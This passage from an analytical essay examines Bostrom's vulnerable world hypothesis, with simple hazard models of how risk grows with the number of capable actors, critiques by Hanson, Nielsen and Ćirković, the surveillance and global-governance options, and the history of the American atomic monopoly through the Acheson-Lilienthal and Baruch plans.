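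Nuclear weapons could also spread to more people without becoming easier to make. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) recalls the fear that Soviet weapons and fissile material would "leak" after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the concern after 2001 about groups the size of gangs or cults. A group with one stolen bomb could devastate a city, but it would still be far short of 1,200 bombs.

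### Catastrophes that nobody chooses

Bostrom describes two further types. In Type-2b, a great many people each do a little damage because it benefits them, and the total devastates civilisation. His example is a version of global warming in which the same emissions as in our world heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. No single actor is decisive in this case, so restricting one person's access would achieve almost nothing.

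In Type-0, somebody accidentally causes the devastation by using a technology with a hidden danger. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. If the calculations had been wrong, the test would have ended life on Earth. In 1954 American scientists did get a calculation wrong. They predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

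One laboratory can therefore be decisive by accident. Competition makes such accidents more likely. Bostrom suggests that the leaders of the Manhattan Project might have accepted a known 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere to reduce the chance that Nazi Germany would be the only country with the bomb. He would class that case as a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivalry gives the actors a reason to take the risk.

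### How the danger grows with the number of actors

If a capability is decisive in anyone's hands, one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe. We can then calculate the annual hazard, the probability of a catastrophe in a given year. Suppose N actors have the capability, each has a probability p of attempting an attack in any year, and each attempt has a probability q of succeeding.

The probability that a particular actor attacks and succeeds this year is pq, so the probability that this doesn't happen is 1 − pq. If the actors are independent, we multiply this by itself once for each actor to get the probability that none of them succeeds. The annual hazard is whatever remains:

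1 − (1 − pq)^N

When Npq is much smaller than 1, this is approximately Npq. Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million and every attempt succeeds, so q is 1.

| Capable actors (N) | Annual hazard | Chance of catastrophe within fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

The danger in this example comes from how many people have the capability, since nobody is more malicious in the bottom row than in the top one.

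Limits on access lower N, deterrence lowers p, and both defence and policing that catches attackers before they finish lower q. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, a tenfold cut in any of them has practically the same effect. If there were 10,000 actors to begin with, such a cut would reduce the annual hazard from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and the fifty-year risk from 39 per cent to 5 per cent.

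With a million actors, a tenfold cut is not nearly enough. The annual hazard falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the risk over fifty years is still above 99 per cent. Lowering that risk to 1 per cent would take a reduction of about 5,000-fold. Policing alone would have to stop 4,999 of every 5,000 attempts to achieve this. Alternatively, deterrence, defence and limits on access could achieve it together if each contributed a reduction of about seventeenfold.

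### Sotos's model of the lifetime of civilisations

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses almost the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology would last. He writes the probability that it survives for y years as

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

If E individuals, groups or states could each end civilisation, and each has an annual probability P of doing so, its median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. With 10,000 such actors and an annual probability of one in a million for each, that is about 70 years.

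To gauge how large E could become, Sotos counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. He argues that because so many people have relevant skills, a few innovations could quickly bring E to 10,000, though he doesn't claim that these people could end civilisation now. Even if P were one in ten million, the accumulated risk would then reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

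Sotos's P is broader than p because it covers accidents and incompetence as well as deliberate attacks. He has no equivalent of q, because he assumes that the technology never fails once somebody triggers it. In his model, defence reduces E, because somebody whose weapon the world can reliably stop no longer counts. This works less well for partial defences. A vaccine that stops half of all attacks halves q, but it's less clear whom it removes from E.

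He also keeps E constant in his main model, although the number of people with a technology usually grows. When he lets E grow by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to less than 200. The model may be too pessimistic if people eventually invent a defence, but Sotos replies that dangerous technologies may keep arriving, each requiring a new defence.

What counts as the end also matters. Sotos describes an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has an annual chance of one in ten million of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. Cooper found that extinction, which he defined as a population below 4,000, took 8,000 years on average. But on those numbers, about a thousand people would be expected to attack in the first year, and the first typical attack would meet Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe.

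### Actors who differ or influence each other

Real people are not all equally likely to attack. As long as everyone's probability is small, these differences hardly affect the annual hazard, which depends mainly on the sum of the probabilities. Ten thousand people at one in a million each are about as dangerous as one person at 1 per cent and 9,999 who would never attack. The differences matter more if somebody is almost certain to attack. Ten thousand people at one in ten thousand each give an annual hazard of 63 per cent. If one of them is certain to attack and succeed and the rest never would, the average probability is the same but the hazard is 100 per cent.

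Sotos concludes that his survival times are a best case for any given average P. This is right if P differs between actors, but not if all actors share the same P and we are unsure what it is. Suppose 10,000 people share an annual probability that we think is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is one in a million, but the risk over fifty years is 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if we knew the probability was one in a million.

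The choice of remedy depends heavily on how people differ. A licence that excludes nine-tenths of users might achieve nothing if the dangerous ones keep their access. Good screening might find those few and remove most of the danger while leaving N almost unchanged. Deterrence does little about what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. If they account for half the danger, even perfect deterrence of everyone else will only halve p. A tenfold cut in p would be as useful as a tenfold cut in N, but it may not be possible.

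It is also doubtful that attacks would be independent of each other. Bostrom expects one attack with an easy weapon to give other people the idea. Imitators make no difference if the first attack is a catastrophe, but they matter a lot for bombs that destroy one city each, because many attacks could follow soon after.

The assumption of independence fails most clearly for states that fear a first strike, because each state's p then depends on what it expects the others to do. A lone holder has nobody to pre-empt, so the problem arises only when a second holder appears. Sotos's model is therefore least convincing for nuclear weapons, where he puts E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and treats them as independent.

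The formula also assumes that one success is enough, which we can't know for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom thinks that if we learned only that a technology would let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be roughly as likely to let them kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for a catastrophe could then be anything from one to over a thousand. Halving the apocalyptic residual would help only if that number lay between the old total and the new one. Bostrom suggests that this would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent.

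## The argument that only central control or catastrophe can last

The argument for central control is much older than nuclear weapons. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. Nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, so people without a government have good reason to attack before they are attacked. Hobbes concluded that they need a common power that can keep them all in awe.

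Hobbes did not think that kings needed a common power above them. Kings always kept their weapons pointed at each other, like gladiators, but their subjects could still farm and trade, so they were much less miserable than people with no government.

In 1945 the atomic bomb convinced many scientists and philosophers that states needed a common power too. That November, Albert Einstein proposed in the *Atlantic Monthly* that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should set up a world government with power over all military matters. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. *One World or None*, a 1946 book in which atomic scientists and others explained the bomb to the American public, included "There Is No Defense", by the physicist Louis Ridenour, and a contribution from Einstein.

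The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in the same year that only an international government with a monopoly on serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars. In *Unpopular Essays* (1950) he predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: human extinction, a return to barbarism after a huge loss of population, or a single world government that held all the major weapons.

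None of these happened, but Russell did give a date. Without one, the claim that only central control or catastrophe can last is very hard to refute, because anyone who believes it can say that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives no date. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

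1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are involved.
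3. People and states have diverse motives. Many largely pursue their own interests, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Einstein and Russell worried mainly about states. Bostrom, like Hobbes, also worries about individuals, but he asks much more of the authorities. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and society survives them. It might not survive if each murderer could kill a billion people, so the police would have to stop almost every attempt beforehand.

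### Seven premises

The claim that only central control or catastrophe can last rests on seven premises. Bostrom does not assert all of them.

| Premise | Bostrom's position |
| --- | --- |
| 1. People will reach a decisive capability. | An open question. |
| 2. Enough actors will get it that some will use it. | Likely if the capability is easy enough to use, or if states have strong reasons to strike first. |
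| 3. Defence cannot contain the damage. | True of some technologies, perhaps. An affordable defence would end the danger. |
| 4. Deterrence cannot stop everyone. | True of sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police caught every attacker. |
| 5. Narrower limits on access will not hold. | Partly true. Targeted measures would protect against some dangers, perhaps only for a time. |
| 6. Only preventive policing and global governance remain. | True if we want a general ability to cope with whatever people invent. Some dangers would require only one of the two. |
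| 7. Such control would itself last without producing a catastrophe. | Not asserted. He gives no overall verdict on whether such control would be desirable. |

The conclusion that only central control or catastrophe can last depends on all seven assumptions. If a good vaccine or a scarce material could contain the danger permanently, a world of many independent states could last. If central control would eventually cause a catastrophe itself, it can't last.

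An argument with seven premises can easily be weak even if each premise is plausible. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all seven were true would be only 21 per cent.

This matters less for Bostrom, because his conclusion is more modest. He argues that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason, which others may outweigh, to strengthen policing and global governance. He thinks the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Even a 21 per cent chance might therefore be a weighty reason, although it would be a poor basis for concluding that humanity has only two options.

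### Whether anyone will find such a capability

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making small groups more dangerous. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, though many people in the technology industry said the trend existed.

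He quoted two people who had looked for such a trend. In 2012 the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

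A commenter on the post pointed out that cost per death is a poor guide to what a thief could do, because thieves don't pay to develop the weapons they steal. Extrapolating from a trend can also miss a sudden jump. In early 1945 the largest bombs weighed about ten tonnes, and that August a single bomb exploded over Hiroshima with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT. But that jump took an enormous government project, so it is weak evidence that a small group could ever make a similar one.

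Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Speaking as an expert in explosives, Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, and his view was sensible given what he knew about explosives, because the bomb only seems plausible to somebody who understands chain reactions.

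Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. One could also take a position in between, and put the chance of reaching such a capability at, say, 30 per cent.

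We cannot test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies people might ever invent. Nielsen thinks people therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields. In his view, a physicist or chemist, who has often seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, will find a hidden danger easier to believe in than an economist.

Hanson's evidence should make us less confident that such a capability is close. It is much weaker evidence about whether one could ever be found, which matters because the first premise has no time limit.

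Hanson also objected to the method. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worried that extreme and unlikely scenarios likewise make bad policy. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against one that more government would cause. He thought existing institutions handle extreme scenarios particularly badly, and that Bostrom should have looked for unfamiliar dangers of central control as well as unfamiliar benefits. The published paper does list some dangers. For example, a bad ideology might capture a world government, with no independent countries left to show that something else works better. Bostrom does not try to weigh these dangers, but he warns readers not to infer that they are small.

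### Stopping or steering research

The hypothesis applies only if technology keeps developing, so one way to avoid it would be to stop that development. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless as a general solution, because people all over the world would have to give up inventing things, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a disaster.

Bostrom is more hopeful about avoiding particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might take less energy and a smaller plant than other methods. This would make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make it easier to produce material for bombs in secret. More generally, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it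 is better to have the vaccine before the pathogen.

This gains time, but it does not help much if the protective technology is far harder to develop than the destructive one, or if no protection is possible.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom for the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says he thinks Bostrom gives up too soon on steering technological development. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Ćirković would rather look into the urn first, by making a map of possible technologies that shows which inventions lead to which others and where the dangers are, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Even a rough map could be useful, just as a good mechanic can fix a car from a rough mental map without knowing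 every part. Forecasters already make partial maps for industries such as aerospace.

Ćirković admits that earlier experts' mistakes about what was impossible do not prove that anyone can make this map. The bigger problem is that a map of the most destructive inventions would be very useful to anyone who wanted to build one. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can create risks in this way. Someone would also have to stop people from pursuing the dangerous research it identified. A good map might make central control much narrower, since the authorities could watch a few kinds of research and leave everyone else alone, but they would still need enforcement.

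### Changing motives and closing particular gaps

Another way out would be to change what people want. Bostrom thinks this could help with a few powerful governments, but it is much less promising for a weapon that any one person could use to destroy civilisation.

Screening could still help for a while. When a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, and it may take several years before an average person can. If employers vetted these specialists carefully during that time, governments would have longer to prepare more permanent measures.

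Bostrom suggests other targeted measures for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could license amateur biologists and keep better track of important equipment. He thinks it might be prudent to start with such measures, but cautions that they would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of.

### The High-tech Panopticon

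Bostrom turns to preventive policing as a general solution to the problem of individuals. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive this could be. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. AI software interprets the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take off their tags only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigator needs to see them.

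Bostrom calculates that if the system's cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that price, he thinks the system would probably save money overall by preventing ordinary crime.

False alarms might be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom expects that if easy nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 in the world, and at that ratio the authorities would lock up 800,000 innocent people. They could stay within that limit while catching every plotter only if they were wrong about no more than one innocent person in 10,000. If they were wrong about one in a hundred, they would lock up 80 million. Bostrom mentions milder options, such as making only suspects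 wear the tags, or keeping suspects away from the equipment they would need.

Surveillance might also create attackers. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, some of whom embrace its ideology while others come to despise humanity. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which heavier surveillance leads to more oppression, and so to more people who want to destroy everything.

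The circle is plausible, but Ćirković supports it with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarianism, so we don't know how strong the effect is. It would have to be very strong to outweigh the benefit of an effective system. If surveillance stopped 99 of every 100 attacks and doubled the number of people who wanted to attack, the danger would still fall fiftyfold. With the same doubling, a system that stopped only half of all attacks would not reduce the danger. Ćirković recommends research on deradicalising people, and he accepts that if we are unlucky enough, something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

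Nielsen proposes aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while giving people very strong guarantees of their freedom and privacy. He does not yet have a design for it, but he thinks there should be plenty of room to improve on existing surveillance, because governments have usually put the interests of the regime first and allowed little outside oversight.

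### Global governance and the problem of timing

Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks it might even make the problem worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

If states have strong reasons to strike first, he thinks the solution is an authority that can forbid them all to do so. It could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and it could carry out whatever inspections were needed to make sure nobody built new ones. It might also keep some weapons of its own in case somebody cheated.

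Bostrom thinks it would be risky for governments to wait until they saw a specific danger before building all this, because a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to set up, whereas a blogger could explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon within a week of its publication. States are also slow to agree. They lived with the fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, though they did better with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

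Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

### Degrees of central control

Central control can be narrow or broad in what it covers, and it can apply to one country, a group of countries or the whole world. How widely it has to apply depends on the capability.

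Control within each state might be enough if the weapon could only do local damage, because a country that policed its own people well would be fairly safe whatever its neighbours did. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one careless country would endanger everyone. Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the necessary safeguards, even a well-governed one whose constitution gives its citizens a right to privacy.

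A group of states can be enough if its members control a choke point. For example, an agreement between the fourteen countries with significant uranium-enrichment facilities would cover nearly all of the world's capacity without other governments' consent. The agreement would work only until someone else built a plant or found a method that did not need one. A group can also be enough when the danger comes from its own members. Two states that each fear a first strike by the other need an arrangement between themselves, and a world government is only one way to get it.

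Worldwide control is necessary when anyone anywhere could cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials. Even then, the authority exercising it could have fairly narrow powers. Bostrom wants it to be able to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but his argument doesn't justify making states cooperate on anything else.

Central control would not require a world government in the usual sense. Bostrom says that, for his hypothesis, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone in a sufficiently dire emergency. But that superpower would alone hold decisive power, and the rest of the world would have to hope that it used this power only in emergencies.

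### What "lasting" means

An arrangement can last in the sense that nobody can overthrow it, or in the sense that it is unlikely to end in catastrophe. A world government might be impossible to overthrow and still release a deadly pathogen by accident.

We can make the second sense precise using the annual hazard. If the hazard is always h, the probability of getting through t years without a catastrophe is

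(1 − h)^t

However small h is, this approaches zero over time. If h changes from year to year, we instead multiply together each year's chance of survival.

| Annual hazard | Catastrophe within a century | Within a thousand years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Always 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01% at first, doubling every 20 years | 8% | almost 100% | 100% |

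A world whose hazard starts at 1 per cent can therefore be safer in the long run than one whose hazard stays at 0.01 per cent, if the first world's hazard falls quickly enough. A slower fall may not be enough. If the hazard in year n is 1/(100 + n), for example, it starts at about 1 per cent and falls to 0.1 per cent after nine centuries. The chance of surviving the first n years is then 100/(100 + n), which is 50 per cent after one century and 10 per cent after nine, and keeps falling towards zero.

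The simplest version of the argument is that a divided world risks catastrophe every year, so one must eventually happen. But the same reasoning applies to a world under central control, which could suffer a civil war, a terrible accident or mass killing by its own rulers. Bostrom concedes that stronger policing or global governance could make civilisation more vulnerable overall. For example, leaders with powerful surveillance might be more likely to make foolish decisions about technologies with hidden dangers.

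Whether a divided world or central control is safer depends on the annual risk of catastrophe under each and how that risk changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk in a divided world starts at 0.5 per cent a year and halves every fifty years as defences improve, while the risk under central control stays at 0.05 per cent a year. Over the first century, the cumulative risk is 24 per cent in the divided world and 5 per cent under central control. The two are equal after about seven centuries, at 30 per cent, and from then on the cumulative risk is higher under central control. Establishing central control might also be dangerous, especially if it took a war. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe during the transition would cancel out its whole advantage over the first century.

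Nobody knows the real numbers, but there are reasons to expect a particular danger to fade. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. Some of his critics conclude that faster research would make us safer, because it would bring defences sooner. If a weapon creates a hazard of 1 per cent a year until a defence arrives, cutting the wait from twenty years to ten would reduce the total risk from 18 per cent to 10 per cent. This assumes that a defence is possible and that people can deploy it as fast as they invent it. Faster research would also bring the next weapon sooner, and if new weapons keep arriving before the old dangers have faded, the overall hazard may not fall.

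If the hazard does fall, central control might be worth having for a few dangerous decades but not permanently. The authority would then have to give up its power once the danger had passed, and a world government would have no rival to force it to. Such a government could also be terrible without raising the annual hazard. Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe counts only deaths and lost output, so a government that imprisoned its opponents for ever might not meet it.

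## Sole possession: the American nuclear monopoly and the plan for international ownership

From August 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No other state has come as close to sole possession of a weapon that many people thought would be decisive against rivals. Some people wanted the United States to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, to make it accept international control. The American government instead offered to hand its bombs to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused the conditions. The monopoly ended without central control or a catastrophe.

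### A small arsenal

The monopoly was much weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the number of American bombs at about seven in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. These numbers were so secret that even the people planning to use the bombs did not know them, and in January 1946 one group of military planners assumed they had 196. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal, then head of the American atomic programme, told him how few there were.

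The air force also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs, and planners knew too little about the Soviet Union to choose targets well. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had recently lost more than 20 million people in the war with Germany without surrendering.

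The Soviet Union could not bomb American cities, but it could occupy Paris. It still had 175 divisions after demobilising, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in continental Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think that in a general war the Soviet Union would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of people in allied countries, though they admit to having no clear source for these figures.

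The atomic bomb therefore did not give the United States a decisive advantage over its rivals in the 1940s, because the Soviet Union could still respond to a devastating atomic attack by doing terrible damage itself.

### The case for using the monopoly

Advocates of acting early argued that the Soviet Union would build a bomb and that the two powers would then eventually go to war. They thought that war would be far worse than one fought while only the United States had atomic weapons, so they wanted the United States to confront the Soviet Union while it could still win.

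Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay all favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the American plan for international control. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted no ultimatum and said that if anyone suggested bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

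Bertrand Russell, the best-known advocate of a threat, hoped it would push the Soviet Union into the world government he wanted. His statements changed over time, and *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) traces the changes closely.

| Date | What Russell proposed | Whether he expected the Soviet Union to give way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1945, magazine article | A confederation of states should invite the Soviet Union to join, and go to war if it still refuses after time to think | He does not say, but he is fairly hopeful in other articles of the time |
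| December 1947, speech | A powerful alliance should tell the Soviet Union to join on its terms or face war | Probably |
| March 1948, magazine article | The same kind of threat | He offers no opinion |
| May 1948, private letter to Walter Marseille | The same kind of threat | No, he does not think it will yield without war |
| November 1948, talk at Westminster School | The West should strengthen its alliance and hope that this deters aggression | He hopes so. If aggression continues, he prefers war before the Soviet Union has the bomb to war afterwards or submission |

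Newspapers reported the Westminster talk as a call for war, and Russell denied that he had urged immediate war. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". But in 1959 he told the BBC it was entirely true that he had advocated preventive war, and that he did not repent of it. He said he had forgotten his earlier views until Marseille published the letter in 1954.

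Perkins thinks the denials were accurate if "preventive war" means attacking without first offering terms, which Russell never proposed. He finds Russell's claim that he forgot harder to believe. In his 1953 denial, Russell referred readers to a letter he had published in 1951, in which he admitted that he had once hoped to make the Soviet Union give way by threatening it. Perkins suspects that Russell, who had become a leader of the peace movement, wanted to divert attention from the Marseille letter, the one place where he recommended a threat he expected to end in war.

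Blitz reads Russell more sympathetically in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, arguing that a conditional threat is not preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession, rather than to a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought the condition made little difference in 1945, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. In a reply to Blitz, Perkins says he cares little about the label, so long as people understand that Russell wanted the West to wage war unless the Soviet Union accepted international controls.

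The distinction matters for judging Russell's intentions, but much less for judging the policy. Russell himself said in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. Anyone deciding whether to issue the ultimatum had to consider what would happen if it was rejected.

Suppose an early war would kill 10 million people and a later one 500 million, and that without international control the later war has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Waiting would then lead to an average of 250 million deaths. If the Soviet Union rejects the ultimatum and the West wins a short war that leads to lasting control, 10 million people die. On these assumptions, the ultimatum is far better than waiting, even if the Soviet Union is certain to reject it.

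But suppose victory has only a one in ten chance of leading to lasting control, and otherwise leaves the chance of a later war unchanged. The average number of deaths from fighting rises to 235 million, barely fewer than from waiting. If we also lower the chance of the later war from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, fighting leads to 32.5 million deaths on average and waiting leads to 25 million. The case for the ultimatum therefore depends on being fairly sure that a great war is coming and that a quick victory would prevent it.

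Neither was at all certain. Perkins points out that the choice between a small war now, a large war later and submission left out peaceful coexistence. Russell had suggested something like it in October 1945, four years before NATO was founded. He thought that, as a second-best arrangement, the United States might be able to keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined an alliance and agreed not to make bombs.

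### Why Washington did not attack

The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Many officials also found the idea of a surprise attack repugnant. NSC-68, a 1950 statement of American strategy, argued that the shock of having launched one would be morally corrosive, and that it would be difficult to create a satisfactory international order afterwards. The difficulty of creating that order is a serious problem for anyone who wants to establish control through war.

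The military obstacles were just as important. The United States had few bombs, did not know where to drop them and could not defend western Europe. Many officials also thought they could contain the Soviet Union without a war, through alliances and the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe.

They also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he claimed in December 1945 that the organisation doing the buying controlled 97 per cent of world output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question his reasoning. People in Washington also joked about the Soviet Union's technical backwardness.

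The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had given a better estimate in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The researcher Carl Shulman has since calculated that the Soviet economy's annual output was roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet Union could clearly afford to try. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners.

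Overconfidence made preventive war seem unnecessary and international control seem less urgent. American public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, by which time the monopoly had ended.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. The committee turned to a board of consultants under Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the board's leading technical adviser and the main author of its report, which appeared in March.

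The consultants thought the simplest scheme, in which every government promised not to make bombs and let inspectors check, would fail. If states kept their own enrichment plants and reactors, they would all be close to being able to make a bomb. Inspectors would have to keep track of every kilogram of material and work out what each government meant to do with it. Rival governments would suspect one another of preparing to break the agreement, and each would have a reason to prepare too.

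Inspectors would also struggle to keep up with the science. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the consultants insisted that any agency guarding against atomic war must be at the forefront of the technology. People who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new danger.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would carry out every dangerous activity itself:

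- It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and refine the ore.
- It would own and run the plants that made fissile material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
- It would do its own research, including research on weapons, so that nobody else was ahead of it.
- It would supply fuel to national power stations, which states could run under its licence and inspection.

International ownership would have centralised control of one technology without creating a general power over governments. It would also have made inspection much easier. If states only promise not to build bombs, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to decide whether its owner is making reactor fuel or preparing a bomb. If no state may own such a plant, finding one is enough to show that its owner has broken the agreement.

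A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its territory by force. The consultants did not think anyone could make this impossible, so they tried to ensure that a seizure would be obvious and gain the government little. It would unmistakably show hostile intent, and the government would still need time to turn the material into bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that other governments could take over the plants on their own soil and start from a similar position. At worst the world would return to an arms race, but other countries would have warning and the aggressor would not have a big head start.

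The scheme had technical weaknesses. The consultants hoped to "denature" power-station fuel, making it unsuitable for bombs by mixing in another form of the same element. They admitted that someone with enough skill could reverse this, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on it. Control of the mines depended on uranium being rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found that it was much more abundant than people had believed.

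The biggest political problem was timing. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of the process, and the consultants set no date for it to stop making more. They also did not say whether the Authority should destroy the bombs or keep them.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made important changes to it. He presented his plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946 and told the delegates they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

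| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mining and refining** | The Authority does it | Private companies do it, subject to licences or inspection | States keep control |
| **Plants that could make bomb material** | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep control |
| **Violations** | The Authority relies mainly on openness and warning | Swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
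| **Security Council veto** | Not addressed | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |
| **American bombs** | The United States hands them over in the last stage | The United States gives them up once control is working | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch strongly emphasised abolishing the veto, because otherwise the Soviet Union could block its own punishment. Several prominent Americans, including Acheson, thought the veto was irrelevant. If a great power started building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

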